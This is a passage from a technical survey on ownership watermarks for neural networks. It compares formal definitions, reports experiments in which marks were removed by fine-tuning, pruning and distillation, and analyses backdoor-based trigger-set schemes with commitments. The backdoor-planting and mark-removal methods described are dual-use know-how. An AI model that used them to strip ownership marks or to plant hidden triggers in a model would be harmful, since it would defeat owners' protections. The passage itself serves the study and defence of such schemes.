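so the attacker wins exactly when $a-r\leq 2\varepsilon$. A verifier that always accepts has $a=r=1$ and loses. So does one that always rejects. But consider a verifier that accepts 60% of attacked copies and 5% of unmarked models. It is right 77.5% of the time, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ the defender wins, even though four thefts in ten go undetected. In the game of Adi and colleagues, a thief who succeeded four times in ten would have broken the scheme.

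### Limits on the thief

Since retraining is always a way out, every workable definition limits the thief's time, data or knowledge.

Adi and colleagues chose to limit time because this is usual in cryptography and fits the guarantees that commitments provide. Pagnotta and colleagues count an attack as a success only if it takes fewer resources than the owner used. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025), the thief may fine-tune for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data), and the mark remained fully detectable within that limit.

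Lukas and colleagues consider limits on computing unrealistic. Training their ImageNet image classifier from scratch took about 100 hours on one rented processor and cost $43. Copying it by a method that removed most of the marks took 23 hours and cost about $10. But large language models can cost millions of dollars to train, as Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) note in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*. A limit on computing is more plausible for them.

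The alternative is to limit the attacker's data. Lukas and colleagues allowed the attacker correct labels for at most a third of the data, reasoning that a thief with more would have no need to steal a model. The tests in *CHIP* (2025) allow 30% of the original training data for the same reason. But Lukas and colleagues also found that the stolen model's predictions were an adequate substitute for correct labels, and that a successful attack needed only about 5,000 unlabelled images on CIFAR-10, though at least 500,000 on ImageNet. Limiting labels therefore does little to stop an attacker unless unlabelled data are also scarce.

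The thief must not know the secret key, and Christ and colleagues also restrict what the thief knows about the original model. Keeping the method secret is a poor safeguard. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), which covers ownership marks in language models, assumes an adversary who holds the weights, controls the public interface and can reproduce the owner's published procedure.

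Some schemes instead limit the size of the alterations they cover. Ngo and colleagues describe a "certified" trigger-set scheme that guarantees the mark survives any change to the weights within a fixed distance. This guarantee holds whatever the thief's resources, but a thief can change the weights by more than that distance and may still have a good model.

### Removal experiments

In the first tests, Adi and colleagues fine-tuned their marked networks with as many examples and epochs as in the original training. Networks marked from the start of training still gave the assigned labels for roughly the same share of trigger inputs as before. Marks added to an already trained network were less durable, and one kind of fine-tuning drastically weakened them on CIFAR-100.

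In 2021 Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against a much wider range of attacks. Some attacks altered the inputs before they reached the stolen model, some altered the model, and others trained a new model on the stolen model's answers. For each pairing of scheme and attack, they assumed that the owner and the attacker both knew all the results and chose their best settings. An attack counted as successful if the verifier no longer accepted the copy and the copy had lost at most five percentage points of accuracy.

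None of the eleven schemes resisted every attack. On CIFAR-10, removing the mark lowered the stolen model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by three points for the most resistant scheme and by at most two for the others. No single attack removed every mark on ImageNet, but a combination of two known techniques removed all eleven on both datasets. Attacks that train a new model were the most effective overall.

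The study also found that the fastest successful attack on Adi and colleagues' trigger-set scheme took negligible time on CIFAR-10. That is too little time to turn a useless network into an accurate one, so the backdoor in that experiment was not persistent as their definition requires.

More recent evaluations have found that ordinary use, such as fine-tuning, can also weaken a mark. Ngo and colleagues tested five trigger-set schemes on CIFAR-10, including the certified one, and fine-tuned the marked networks on images held out of the original training. All five marks weakened, and none was consistently the most durable. Marks in language models can weaken too. In *ForgetMark* (2026), an ownership mark survived when the researchers merged the marked model with another, but it faded as they repeatedly fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations. In *OpenStamp* (2026), every mark tested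 in Llama-2-7B, including one from a scheme called Unremovable, became harder to detect during fine-tuning on about 60 million tokens of web text.

Retraining can sometimes restore a faded mark. Ngo and colleagues retrained the weakened networks on the owner's original data, without the trigger images. If the earlier fine-tuning had been gentle, this partly restored the mark, and in some cases the networks again gave every trigger label. It did not help with models that a thief had trained on the original network's answers. A judge could in principle retrain a suspect model before running the verifier, so that it accepts some copies it would otherwise reject. The judge would need the suspect's weights or a service that allows fine-tuning, and would also have to retrain unmarked models in the same way to confirm that they don't begin to match.

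In several recent schemes, the mark survives pruning (here, deleting individual weights) at least until the model stops being useful. In *DeepTracer* (2025), pruning removed the mark from a CIFAR-10 network only at 90% of the weights, by which point the network no longer worked. In *ComMark* (2025), the verifier still recognised more than 95% of the trigger inputs at the same pruning rate, compared with less than 50% for older schemes. The mark in *ArmSSL* (2026) also remained verifiable for as long as the model was useful.

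Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, produces similar results. In *VertMark* (2026), the mark held up well at eight bits per weight. At four bits it was much weaker in several settings, but the text-generating models had also deteriorated severely. An accuracy requirement excludes such cases, because a thief gains nothing by destroying the model.

These tests show resistance to particular attacks, and a new attack can overturn the result. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Class-feature Watermark* by testing four marks, including some designed to survive when a thief copies the model through its interface. None of eight earlier removal methods defeated all four, so the marks looked durable. A method designed with these marks in mind reduced the recognition rate of each by almost nine-tenths or more, with little loss of accuracy. In one case the attacked model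 was nearly nine percentage points more accurate than the marked one, because embedding the mark had reduced accuracy so much. Their replacement scheme kept a recognition rate of about 70% or more under the same attack.

*SEW* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why some marks last longer. Its experiments used six removal methods, some of which try to reconstruct the trigger. Marks that responded only to their exact key generally resisted removal better than marks that also responded to similar inputs. If many inputs set off a mark, an attacker has a better chance of finding one. However, at least one less specific scheme was still hard to remove.

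### When can an unremovable mark exist?

Experiments cannot settle whether some better scheme would resist every attack within a given budget. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) address this mathematically in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, proving that every learning task has at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack.

They measure resources by circuit size, the number of elementary logic operations a party can perform. In their version of a watermark, the owner trains a classifier with error at most $\epsilon$ and prepares a list of queries for the suspect to answer. Somebody with the owner's resources who trained a model independently can answer with error at most $2\epsilon$. A thief who has the owner's model but fewer resources cannot tell the queries from ordinary inputs and answers them with error above $2\epsilon$, which is how the judge recognises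 a stolen model. Under this definition, a thief with the owner's resources can escape by training a new model. The abstract images of Adi and colleagues would not qualify as queries, because they look nothing like ordinary photographs.

An adversarial defence is a way to train a classifier that, given any queries from an attacker of limited size, either misclassifies at most a $7\epsilon$ share of them or raises an alarm. The classifier does not raise the alarm for ordinary inputs. A transferable attack is a set of ordinary-looking queries that cause too many errors in every classifier trainable within given resources. The attacker does not need to see the classifier.

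The proof treats watermarking as a contest between an owner who writes queries and a thief who tries to answer them correctly or detect them. Each side has a finite number of possible circuits, so the contest has an equilibrium in which neither side can do better by changing strategy. If the thief does well at equilibrium, the thief's strategy can be turned into a defence. The defender trains a classifier, runs the thief's strategy on each list of queries, and raises the alarm if the strategy detects an attack or if its answers differ too often from the classifier's. If the owner does well, the queries defeat thieves with limited resources. They are a watermark if a party with the owner's resources could answer them, and a transferable attack if even that party could not.

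The theorem guarantees much less protection than an owner would want. If training requires a circuit of size $S$, the watermark is secure only against thieves whose circuit size grows more slowly than $\sqrt S/\log S$. For $S=10^{12}$, the square root is a million, so such a thief has less than about a millionth of the owner's resources. By comparison, the $10 copy in Lukas and colleagues' study took almost a quarter of the original training time.

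The three possibilities can overlap. Głuch and colleagues show this with tasks of limited VC-dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the possible classifiers can label in every combination. These tasks always have a defence, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Some also have a watermark, but it is secure only against thieves of size $d/100$, where $d$ is the VC-dimension. Specifying an arbitrary one of these classifiers takes at least $d$ bits, so a thief that small could not read the whole description.

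### Removal as a decision problem

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) instead studies how hard it is to determine whether a given mark can be removed. The problem specifies a network $N$, a region $A$ of normal inputs, a list of trigger inputs outside $A$ with their marked answers, and a size limit $s$. The task is to decide whether some network $N'$ with at most $s$ nodes agrees with $N$ everywhere in $A$ but gives a different answer to at least one trigger.

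This question has the form "is there an $N'$ such that, for all $x$, …?". Problems of this form belong to the complexity class $\Sigma_2^P$ if the objects involved have short descriptions and the final condition is easy to check. Wurm proves that the removal problem is in this class for common types of network if the weights of $N'$ have a limited number of digits. The form also explains a weakness of removal experiments, which can show that a particular $N'$ fails but can certify a mark as irremovable only by ruling out every candidate.

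The formal problem requires exact agreement on normal inputs, but in a real dispute a thief would tolerate a small loss of accuracy. It also counts a mark as removed when a single trigger answer changes, whereas a verifier with a threshold would still accept.

The size limit matters even more, because with a few spare nodes the answer is always "yes". Suppose a network outputs $x$ for every positive input. Normal inputs run from 0 to 1, and the trigger is 3, where the marked output is 3. An extra node can output $x-1$ when $x$ is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise. Adding its value to the network's output changes nothing between 0 and 1 but changes the output at the trigger from 3 to 5. The same construction works for any network in which each node outputs its weighted sum when positive and 0 otherwise. Linear inequalities define the region $A$, so every trigger outside it violates at least one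 of them. A node can detect the violation, and one extra node per hidden layer can carry the signal to the output. The problem is therefore difficult only when $N'$ has to be about as small as $N$ or smaller.

Wurm's result does not establish the paper's conclusion that claims of provenance rest on a "$\Sigma_2^P$ assumption". Membership in $\Sigma_2^P$ only puts an upper limit on a problem's difficulty, and the class includes easy problems. Wurm conjectures, but does not prove, that removal is among the hardest problems in the class. Even a proof would concern the worst case over all networks, for a solver who knows the triggers, whereas a thief has one particular network and does not know its triggers.

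## What does it mean to reject an unrelated model or a wrong key?

A verifier can uphold a false ownership claim either by accepting the owner's key on a competitor's unrelated model or by accepting a stranger's key on the owner's model. In both cases nobody used the key to make the model, and a sound verifier should reject every such pair of key and model. Most published definitions cover only part of this requirement. They differ in what is fixed beforehand, what is random and what an adversary can choose, so a verifier that satisfies one definition can fail another completely.

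### The owner's key on an unmarked model

Lukas and colleagues test the owner's key on an unmarked model. Their formula for integrity uses a key $T$, a marked model $\hat M$, an unmarked model $M_0$ and the extraction procedure $E$:

$$\Delta\big(E(T,\hat M),E(T,M_0)\big)\leq\varepsilon.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the share of matching bits. The key and both models are given, so nothing in the formula is random, and there is no adversary.

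An $\varepsilon$ near zero can suit a zero-bit mark, since an unmarked network may match very few trigger labels. But it is wrong for a multi-bit mark, because two unrelated bit strings agree in about half their positions. If the bits extracted from an unmarked model agreed with the message in almost no positions, that would be evidence of a connection, since anyone could recover the message by flipping every bit.

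Lukas and colleagues also use $\varepsilon$ in their robustness formula, which requires an attacked copy to match the marked model on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the bits. If $\varepsilon$ has the same value throughout, a multi-bit scheme needs it to be about 0.5, and an attack could then change about half the message's bits without violating robustness.

A judge needs something slightly different, namely that an unmarked model seldom reaches the decision threshold $\theta$:

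$$\Pr\big[\Delta(m,E(T,M_0))\geq\theta\big]\leq\delta.$$

The probability is over the owner's choice of key and the training of $M_0$, and the comparison is with the owner's message $m$. It can be tiny even though half the bits are expected to match. For a 256-bit mark, *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* sets the threshold at 88.28% and gives the chance of reaching it by forgery as below $2^{-128}$. With fair random bits, the chance is about $2^{-126}$ for 226 matches (88.28%) and about $2^{-129}$ for 227, so the stated bound requires one more matching bit than the threshold does.

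Pagnotta and colleagues also test the owner's key $k$ on a model $W'$ without the owner's mark, but their formula measures something else:

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Verify}(W_{wtm},k)=\mathrm{Verify}(W',k)\big]\ll\tfrac12.$$

They call this the probability of a false positive. It is actually the probability that the verifier gives the same answer for the marked model $W_{wtm}$ and the other model, and two rejections count as the same answer. Suppose the verifier accepts the marked model with probability $a$ and the other model with probability $r$, independently. The answers then agree with probability

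$$ar+(1-a)(1-r).$$

If $a=1$, this equals $r$, the true false positive rate. If $a=0.8$ and $r=0$, it equals 0.2, although the verifier makes no false accusations. A verifier that rejects every marked model and accepts every unmarked one gets a perfect score of zero, and only the separate acceptance condition excludes that verifier.

Lou, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels*, state the requirement more clearly. They put the mark in a network's architecture, the arrangement of its operations, instead of its weights. An automated search designs the network, and the owner embeds the mark by fixing some of the search's choices. To check for the mark, the judge infers the architecture from the activity of the processor's cache memory. Their uniqueness condition requires that the owner's verification key pass with probability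 at most $\delta$ on a common model, meaning one that somebody else built with the same search method and data but without the marking key.

Innocent models found by the same search on the same data are the most likely to resemble the owner's, so they make a demanding test. Suppose the owner fixes the operation on four connections, with three options for each. A random choice of operations matches any given architecture on all four with probability $1/3^4$, or one in 81. But if the search, on this data, independently picks each of the owner's four operations 80% of the time, a competitor's network matches with probability 41%. Averaged over all the marks the owner could have drawn, the probability of a match is still one in 81.

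### A verifier that detects any mark

A verifier can reject every unmarked model and still accept wrong keys. For example, it might ignore the key and only look for signs that a model carries some mark. Such a detector is realistic. Wang and Kerschbaum (2021) note in *RIGA*, a paper on hiding a mark in a network's weights, that the method of Uchida and colleagues detectably changes the distribution of weights in the marked layer. To test how well several schemes hide their marks, Wang and Kerschbaum trained detectors on 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked networks per scheme.

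An accurate detector of this kind would accept the owner's model and reject unmarked ones, so it would meet the acceptance condition and the integrity requirement. But if two companies marked their models with the same scheme, each could use its own key to claim the other's model, and a stranger could claim either model with a made-up key.

### A random wrong key on the marked model

Li and colleagues cover wrong keys but not unrelated models. Besides acceptance of the true key, their correctness condition requires

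$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{verify}(M_{\mathrm{WM}},\mathrm{key}_{\mathrm{ADV}})=0\big]\geq1-\epsilon.$$

The key $\mathrm{key}_{\mathrm{ADV}}$ is sampled at random from the key space, so the adversary named in the subscript chooses nothing. The test includes only the marked model.

In this description, Embed returns the verifier together with the marked model, so it can write the owner's key into the verifier. For example, Embed could leave the model unchanged and return a program that outputs 1 if the submitted key equals the stored key. The program always accepts the true key, and it accepts a random 128-bit key with probability $2^{-128}$. Both inequalities hold, but the program ignores the model, so anyone with the true key can claim any model.

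This empty scheme also meets the other requirements that Li and colleagues set for an ownership proof. Fine-tuning, pruning, distillation and overwriting have no effect because the verifier's output doesn't depend on the model. Nobody can tell the marked model from the clean one, or work out from it which key the owner used, because the two models are identical. Under their definitions, the scheme is also provably secure against what they call a spoil attack, in which an adversary who has seen the key and the verifier tries to make the verifier reject. Li and colleagues say it is unknown whether any scheme has this property.

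Fixing one public verifier for everybody before any key exists would rule out this trick, because the verifier could not contain the owner's key, but the wrong-key condition would still be too weak. Suppose Mark attaches a label to the model file naming the owner's verification key, and the public verifier rejects only files whose label names a different key. On the marked model, the true key passes and wrong keys fail. An unrelated model has no label, so the verifier accepts it with any key. A thief could defeat this scheme by changing the label, but the scheme still meets the wrong-key condition, which does not require resistance to tampering.

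### A key chosen before the model exists

A dishonest claimant will not pick a key at random if a better one is available. Adi and colleagues allow for this in a condition they call non-trivial ownership, defined by a game:

1. The adversary outputs a key pair $(\tilde{\mathrm{mk}},\tilde{\mathrm{vk}})$.
2. An honest owner runs MModel, with a separate key pair, and gets the marked model $\hat M$.
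3. The adversary wins if $\mathrm{Verify}(\tilde{\mathrm{mk}},\tilde{\mathrm{vk}},\hat M)=1$.

Every efficient adversary must have only a negligible chance of winning. The adversary chooses a key and cannot change it afterwards. The training run, the owner's key and the marking are random.

The bit-string scheme of Uchida and colleagues fails this test because its verifier decodes a sum of exactly zero as a 1. A claimant can submit a secret matrix of zeros with the message 111…1. Every sum is then zero, so any model of the right shape gives a perfect match. The adversary in the game can submit this matrix and win, but it does not affect the condition of Li and colleagues, because an honest owner who draws the entries from a normal distribution will never draw it.

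Even if the zero matrix is banned, a claimant can use a key whose rows are all identical. Every bit of the message then comes out the same, so a claimant who guesses between all ones and all zeros will be right about half the time. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* has a better remedy, in which the verifier also checks that the message is a hash of the key. The hash of the zero matrix looks like a random string, so the 111…1 that the verifier reads will match only about half of its bits.

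Non-trivial ownership implies the wrong-key condition if both average over the same training runs, because an adversary can generate a key honestly. It implies nothing about unmarked models. Adi and colleagues describe the aim as preventing advance claims to "arbitrary models that are unknown to him", but the game tests only $\hat M$. The label scheme therefore satisfies non-trivial ownership, even though its verifier would accept the adversary's key on every model without a label. Honest key generation uses fresh random strings, so the adversary cannot predict the owner's verification key, and the verifier rejects the adversary's key on the labelled model.

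The experiment in the same study tests the owner's trigger set on unmarked networks, the opposite pair, so it measures integrity. The trigger-set construction also gives more protection than the game requires, because its proof of non-trivial ownership relies on the model's accuracy rather than on whether the model is marked.

The printed game also favors the owner because its adversary has no source of correct labels, unlike the adversaries in the removal and forgery games. A real claimant may well have data, and could train several models and search for a key that all of them pass.

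### A formula that no extractor can fail

Wang and Kerschbaum use the name non-trivial ownership for a condition aimed at the same fraud, in which an attacker finds a key that reads a predictable message from any network. For every key $k$, they require

$$\Pr_{w\in\mathbb W,\,m\in\mathbb M}\big[\mathrm{Extract}(w,k)=m\big]\approx\frac{1}{|\mathbb M|},$$

where $\mathbb W$ is the set of possible weights and $\mathbb M$ the set of possible messages.

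An extractor that returns 101 whatever the weights and the key satisfies the formula exactly, because a message drawn at random from the eight possibilities is 101 one time in eight. Yet a claimant who registers the message 101 can claim every model. No extractor can violate the formula if $m$ is uniformly random and independent of $w$, because the extractor returns a single message for each $w$, and a random $m$ equals that message with probability $1/|\mathbb M|$. The constant extractor also satisfies their unforgeability formula, which requires extraction with a random key to be equally likely to return a given message from any two models.

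The repair is to fix the message before drawing the weights:

$$\Pr_{w}\big[\mathrm{Extract}(w,k)=m\big]\approx\frac{1}{|\mathbb M|}\quad\text{for every }k\text{ and every }m.$$

The constant extractor now fails, since the probability is 1 for the message 101. The scheme of Uchida and colleagues also fails, because of the zero matrix. But the repaired version may be stricter than necessary. A weak key does no harm if nobody can find it, just as a hash function is useful even though some inputs must share a hash. The game of Adi and colleagues handles this better by counting only keys that an efficient adversary can produce.

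A constant extractor is a practical concern in RIGA because the extractor is a neural network that the owner trains while embedding the mark. The network could learn to return the owner's message for any input. Wang and Kerschbaum guard against this by having the extractor map all other weights to random messages, but their formula would not show whether this safeguard had failed.

Their appendix then explains the condition differently, as a requirement that an owner must not recover the message from an unmarked model, which is integrity. In the experiment, Alice and Bob embed the same logo in separately trained networks of identical design, each with their own extractor. Alice's extractor recovers only an extremely blurred image from Bob's network. This is reassuring evidence about wrong keys on marked models, but the experiment does not test an unmarked model, and one blurred image does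 not give an error rate.

### A fixed model and a random key

Christ and colleagues reverse the order used by Adi and colleagues. Their soundness condition fixes the model, which can be any list of numbers $x$, and then draws the key:

$$\Pr_{\mathrm{sk}\leftarrow\mathrm{Setup}(1^\lambda)}\big[\mathrm{Detect}_{\mathrm{sk}}(x)=\mathrm{true}\big]\leq\mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

Soundness covers both kinds of false claim. A competitor's unmarked model and a model that somebody else marked with a different key both count as fixed, because neither depends on the owner's key. Soundness therefore excludes the label scheme and the detector that accepts any mark. It also excludes the program that only compares keys, because that program would accept the owner's key even on a model that existed before the owner drew the key.

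Their detector for weights needs two tests to provide this guarantee. One uses a score that compares $c-x$, the difference between the suspect's biases and the original ones, with the key $\Delta$, whose $n$ entries have standard deviation $\varepsilon$. For an unrelated model, the score averages zero over the choice of key, but its spread grows with the distance between $c$ and $x$. For any fixed threshold, almost half of all keys give a score above it if $c$ and $x$ are far enough apart. The other test, which checks that $c$ is close to $x+\Delta$, is therefore essential.

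The printed limit on that distance, $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2n$, appears too large. For a suspect model just within the limit, the score has a standard deviation of $\tfrac12\varepsilon^3n$. The threshold is $\tau\varepsilon^2n$ for a constant $\tau$, which is $2\tau/\varepsilon$ standard deviations above the average. With $\tau=\varepsilon=0.5$, about 2% of keys would pass however large the vocabulary, whereas Christ and colleagues state that the probability is negligible. A smaller limit would reduce this figure, but a thief could then avoid detection with smaller changes to the biases.

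Soundness does not protect against a chosen key. The zero matrix is a weak key, but honest key generation produces it with probability zero, so it does not affect an average over random keys. A model can also be weak. If the averaged weights in the marked layer are all zero, the scheme of Uchida and colleagues extracts 111…1 with every key. Honest training is very unlikely to produce such a layer, so the game of Adi and colleagues would not reveal this weakness, but soundness would because it applies to every fixed model.

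The gap between random and chosen keys also appears in experiments. *MeMark* (2026) describes a watermark for spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in pulses. No random key reached the threshold of 51 matching bits out of 64, and the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate was 0.01%. In another test, where the threshold was 22 bits out of 32, random keys matched at most 20. But a claimant could make the test accept an unmarked model by fitting the key to it. The conditions above don't rule this out because they cover only keys that are independent of the model. The judge has to establish that independence separately, for example from the date of a commitment.

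### Good on average, bad for one key

Even an honestly generated key can, by chance, produce many false positives, like the small trigger set with easy labels described earlier. *AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) gives an example from text watermarking. A deliberately naive detector uses its key to divide a language model's vocabulary at random into 100 classes and flags a text if the last token falls in the first class. For any given text, this happens with at most about one key in 100. But if a key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector will flag most human writing.

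They therefore add a condition called soundness given a key. Restated for models, with $\mathcal H$ standing for any population of unrelated models, it is

$$\Pr_{k}\Big[\Pr_{M\sim\mathcal H}\big[\mathrm{Verify}(k,M)=1\big]>\alpha\Big]\leq\beta.$$

At most a share $\beta$ of keys may have a false positive rate above $\alpha$. A scheme that is sound on average can meet this requirement by using a stricter threshold. To get $\alpha=1\%$ and $\beta=5\%$, the owner sets the threshold so that the average false positive rate across keys is $\alpha\beta$, or 0.05%. If more than 5% of keys had a rate above 1%, they alone would push the average over 0.05%.

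The stricter threshold misses more genuine marks. Gloaguen and colleagues found that relaxing the threshold of the best text scheme that provably met the condition, so that it merely passed their statistical check, raised detection of paraphrased text by 13 to 15 percentage points. Two well-known text watermarks, AAR and SynthID, failed the same check in the configurations they tested. Schemes with cryptographically small error rates lose almost no detection by meeting the extra condition, because if the average rate is $2^{-128}$, at most one key in $2^{64}$ has a rate above $2^{-64}$.

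### Independently trained classifiers

Głuch and colleagues count a model as stolen if it answers more than a fraction $2\epsilon$ of the owner's queries wrongly. Their uniqueness property is meant to protect innocent competitors. They explain it as requiring that anyone who trained a model from scratch by the specified procedure, without using the owner's model, be recognised as distinct. The formal definition is much weaker, because it requires only that *there exists* a party with the owner's resources who, with probability at least $c$, answers with error at most $2\epsilon$.

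Suppose $\epsilon=5\%$, and ten laboratories independently train one model each for the same task. One model gets 8% of the owner's queries wrong, and the other nine get 15% wrong. The first model is enough to satisfy the definition, even though the judge rules that the other nine were stolen.

Smaller competitors are worse off still. The definition's unremovability condition requires every party below a certain size to tend to answer badly. The condition is meant for thieves, but it also covers a party that trains its own model without ever looking at the owner's. The definition therefore requires such a party to be accused with at least some minimum probability.

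In the main theorem, uniqueness guarantees that there is an innocent party that answers well with probability at least 21/24, so the judge may still accuse it up to 12.5% of the time. A party below the size limit answers well with probability at most 19/24, so the judge accuses it at least about 21% of the time. These rates are so close that an accusation would be weak evidence of theft. These constants are enough for a theorem about which learning tasks can have watermarks, but a court would need a much wider gap between the two rates.

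### Which condition implies which

To compare the five conditions on equal terms, the table assumes a public verifier, negligible error probabilities and the repaired version of integrity, with the key and the training run both random. "Wrong key" is the condition of Li and colleagues, and "uniqueness" is the formal version in which only one independent party has to pass.

| If a scheme meets this condition… | Integrity | Wrong key | Non-trivial ownership | Soundness | Uniqueness |
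|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | – | no | no | no | yes |
| Wrong key | no | – | no | no | no |
| Non-trivial ownership | no | yes | – | no | no |
| Soundness | yes | yes | no | – | yes |
| Uniqueness | no | no | no | no | – |

The detector that responds to any mark explains the three failures in the integrity row. The label scheme shows that neither the wrong-key condition nor non-trivial ownership protects unmarked models. The zero matrix example shows that soundness and non-trivial ownership are not equivalent, and the example of the nine accused laboratories shows the same for uniqueness and integrity.

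Soundness and non-trivial ownership are the strongest conditions, and neither implies the other. No useful scheme could meet a single condition that merged them by letting an adversary choose both the key and the model, even if neither could be used to make the other. The acceptance condition guarantees that some key $k^*$ passes on some model $M^*$. One program could output a stored copy of $k^*$ and another a stored copy of $M^*$, and the verifier would have to accept. Either the key or the model must therefore come from an honest random process.

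A workable definition can combine an acceptance condition with a two-part rejection condition. The verifier is public and fixed before any key exists. The key $k$ includes everything the claimant submits, such as the message and any "original" weights.

**Acceptance.** If an honest owner generates $k$ and uses it to produce the marked model $\hat M$, then

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Verify}(k,\hat M)=1\big]\geq1-\delta.$$

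**Rejection.** For every efficient adversary $\mathcal A$ with a source of correct labels, and every training procedure $P$ in a stated class,

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Verify}(\tilde k,M)=1:\ \tilde k\leftarrow\mathcal A,\ M\leftarrow P\big]\leq\delta,$$

and for every model $M$ fixed before the key,

$$\Pr_{k\leftarrow\mathrm{KeyGen}}\big[\mathrm{Verify}(k,M)=1\big]\leq\delta.$$

The class of training procedures must include ordinary training without a mark, and also marking with another owner's fresh key.

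When $\delta$ is small, these conditions exclude every counterexample above. The verifier that accepts only unmarked models fails the acceptance condition. If the program that compares keys is public, it cannot contain the owner's key. If the claimant supplies both the key and the stored key it is compared with, the program accepts everything and fails both parts of rejection. The label scheme and the detector of any mark also fail both parts. The zero matrix and the constant extractor fail when the adversary chooses the key, and the layer of zeros fails when the model is fixed. An adversary who can train models can search for an unlucky key, like the one that flags full stops, and submit it. The nine laboratories are protected if their training methods belong to the stated class.

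Choosing that class takes judgement. It cannot contain every procedure, because a program that outputs one stored model is also a procedure. Lou and colleagues choose the same method and data, which is a sensible minimum. It is harder to decide whether to include models built on a shared public base. If the base was available when the claimant chose the key, the claimant could fit the key to it, and the verifier might then accept many models that unrelated developers had fine-tuned from that base. An early commitment date would not expose this fraud, but the judge could detect it by running the verifier on the public base.

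## Can a backdoor and a commitment meet both conditions?

Adi and colleagues build their scheme from a backdoor, which puts the mark into the network, and a commitment, which fixes the key. They present a proof that the scheme satisfies all their conditions. The scheme meets the acceptance condition and rejects randomly drawn keys. But the proof fails for a dishonest claimant who picks the trigger set, so it does not establish non-trivial ownership.

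### Backdoors and strong backdoors

Let $f(x)$ be the label a person would give input $x$. Some inputs, such as abstract images, have no correct label, and for these $f(x)=\bot$. Let $D$ be the set of all inputs and $\overline D$ the subset with a label. A training algorithm is $\varepsilon$-accurate if its models misclassify at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\overline D$. A classifier must also output a class for every input outside $\overline D$. Adi and colleagues assume that it outputs each of the $|L|$ classes with probability $1/|L|$ over the randomness of training.

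A backdoor is a pair $(T,T_L)$. $T$ is the trigger set, and $T_L$ assigns each trigger a label different from $f(x)$. The algorithm Backdoor takes such a pair and a model, and returns a model $\hat M$ with

$$\Pr_{x\in\overline D\setminus T}[\hat M(x)\neq f(x)]\leq\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\Pr_{x\in T}[\hat M(x)\neq T_L(x)]\leq\varepsilon.$$

The same $\varepsilon$ limits the error rate on ordinary inputs and on trigger inputs. The CIFAR-10 network that Adi and colleagues marked from the start of training misclassified 6.19% of test photographs. If $\varepsilon$ is set to 6.19%, the network could get up to six of 100 trigger labels wrong and stay within the limit.

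A strong backdoor comes from a randomised algorithm, SampleBackdoor, whose trigger sets contain at least $n$ inputs. Two independently drawn trigger sets must share an input with only negligible probability, which requires a very large supply of possible triggers. If two owners each drew 100 images from the same library of 10,000, their sets would overlap nearly two-thirds of the time. The backdoor must also be persistent, meaning that removing it takes as much work as training an accurate model.

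### The construction

**KeyGen** runs SampleBackdoor to get $n$ triggers and their wrong labels. It then commits separately to each trigger and each label, using a fresh random string each time. The marking key mk consists of the backdoor and the random strings. The verification key vk, which the owner publishes, consists of the $2n$ commitments.

**Mark** runs Backdoor on the model, either by training a finished network further or by training a new one from scratch.

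**Verify** makes three checks and outputs 1 only if all of them succeed:

1. Every trigger's assigned label differs from its true label.
2. Every commitment in vk opens to the trigger or label in mk.
3. The suspect model gives the assigned label on all but at most $\varepsilon|T|$ triggers.

The first check rules out ordinary photographs with correct labels, which any good classifier would match. Only the last check involves the suspect model.

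### Acceptance and unforgeability

The theorem assumes a strong backdoor, a commitment scheme and a set $\overline D$ whose size grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. The commitments must be statistically hiding, so even someone with unlimited computing power could learn almost nothing about their contents.

Correctness follows because Verify tolerates as many errors as Backdoor may make. The marked model also remains accurate. The backdoor's intended changes affect its answers on at most $n$ natural inputs, which adds at most $n/|\overline D|$ to the error rate. This is negligible because $\overline D$ is so large.

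Unforgeability means that nobody else can use the owner's verification key. Adi and colleagues define it by a game:

1. MModel produces $M$, $\hat M$, mk and vk.
2. The adversary receives $\hat M$, vk and a source of correct labels, and outputs a model $\tilde M$ and a marking key $\tilde{\mathrm{mk}}$.
3. The adversary wins if $\mathrm{Verify}(\tilde{\mathrm{mk}},\mathrm{vk},\tilde M)=1$.

The adversary may submit any model, but has to open the owner's commitments. To prove that no efficient adversary can win, Adi and colleagues suppose that one can. They replace one commitment in vk with a commitment $c$ from an outside challenger. Commitments hide their contents, so the adversary cannot notice the change and wins about as often as before. The adversary must open $c$ to win, but had no information about what the challenger put into it, so this opening will almost certainly differ from the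 challenger's. One commitment then has two openings, which the binding property rules out.

The argument never uses the network, so unforgeability depends entirely on the commitments. The argument does not apply to a thief who publishes a separate verification key. It also fails if mk leaks, for instance through a dishonest judge, because vk does not include its owner's identity and anyone with mk can open it. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, the commitment also covers the claimant's identity and model, so a leaked key would still identify the original owner.

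### The proof of unremovability

For unremovability, Adi and colleagues have to show that publishing vk does not help a thief. Suppose a thief's algorithm removes the mark in much less time than training takes. Adi and colleagues replace the commitments in vk, one trigger and label at a time, with commitments to an unrelated backdoor. Each replacement changes the thief's chance of success negligibly, and so do all $n$ together. The attack must therefore work almost as well with a verification key unrelated to the model.

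Anyone can generate such a key, so the thief's algorithm needs only the marked model. Persistency already rules out any such algorithm faster than training.

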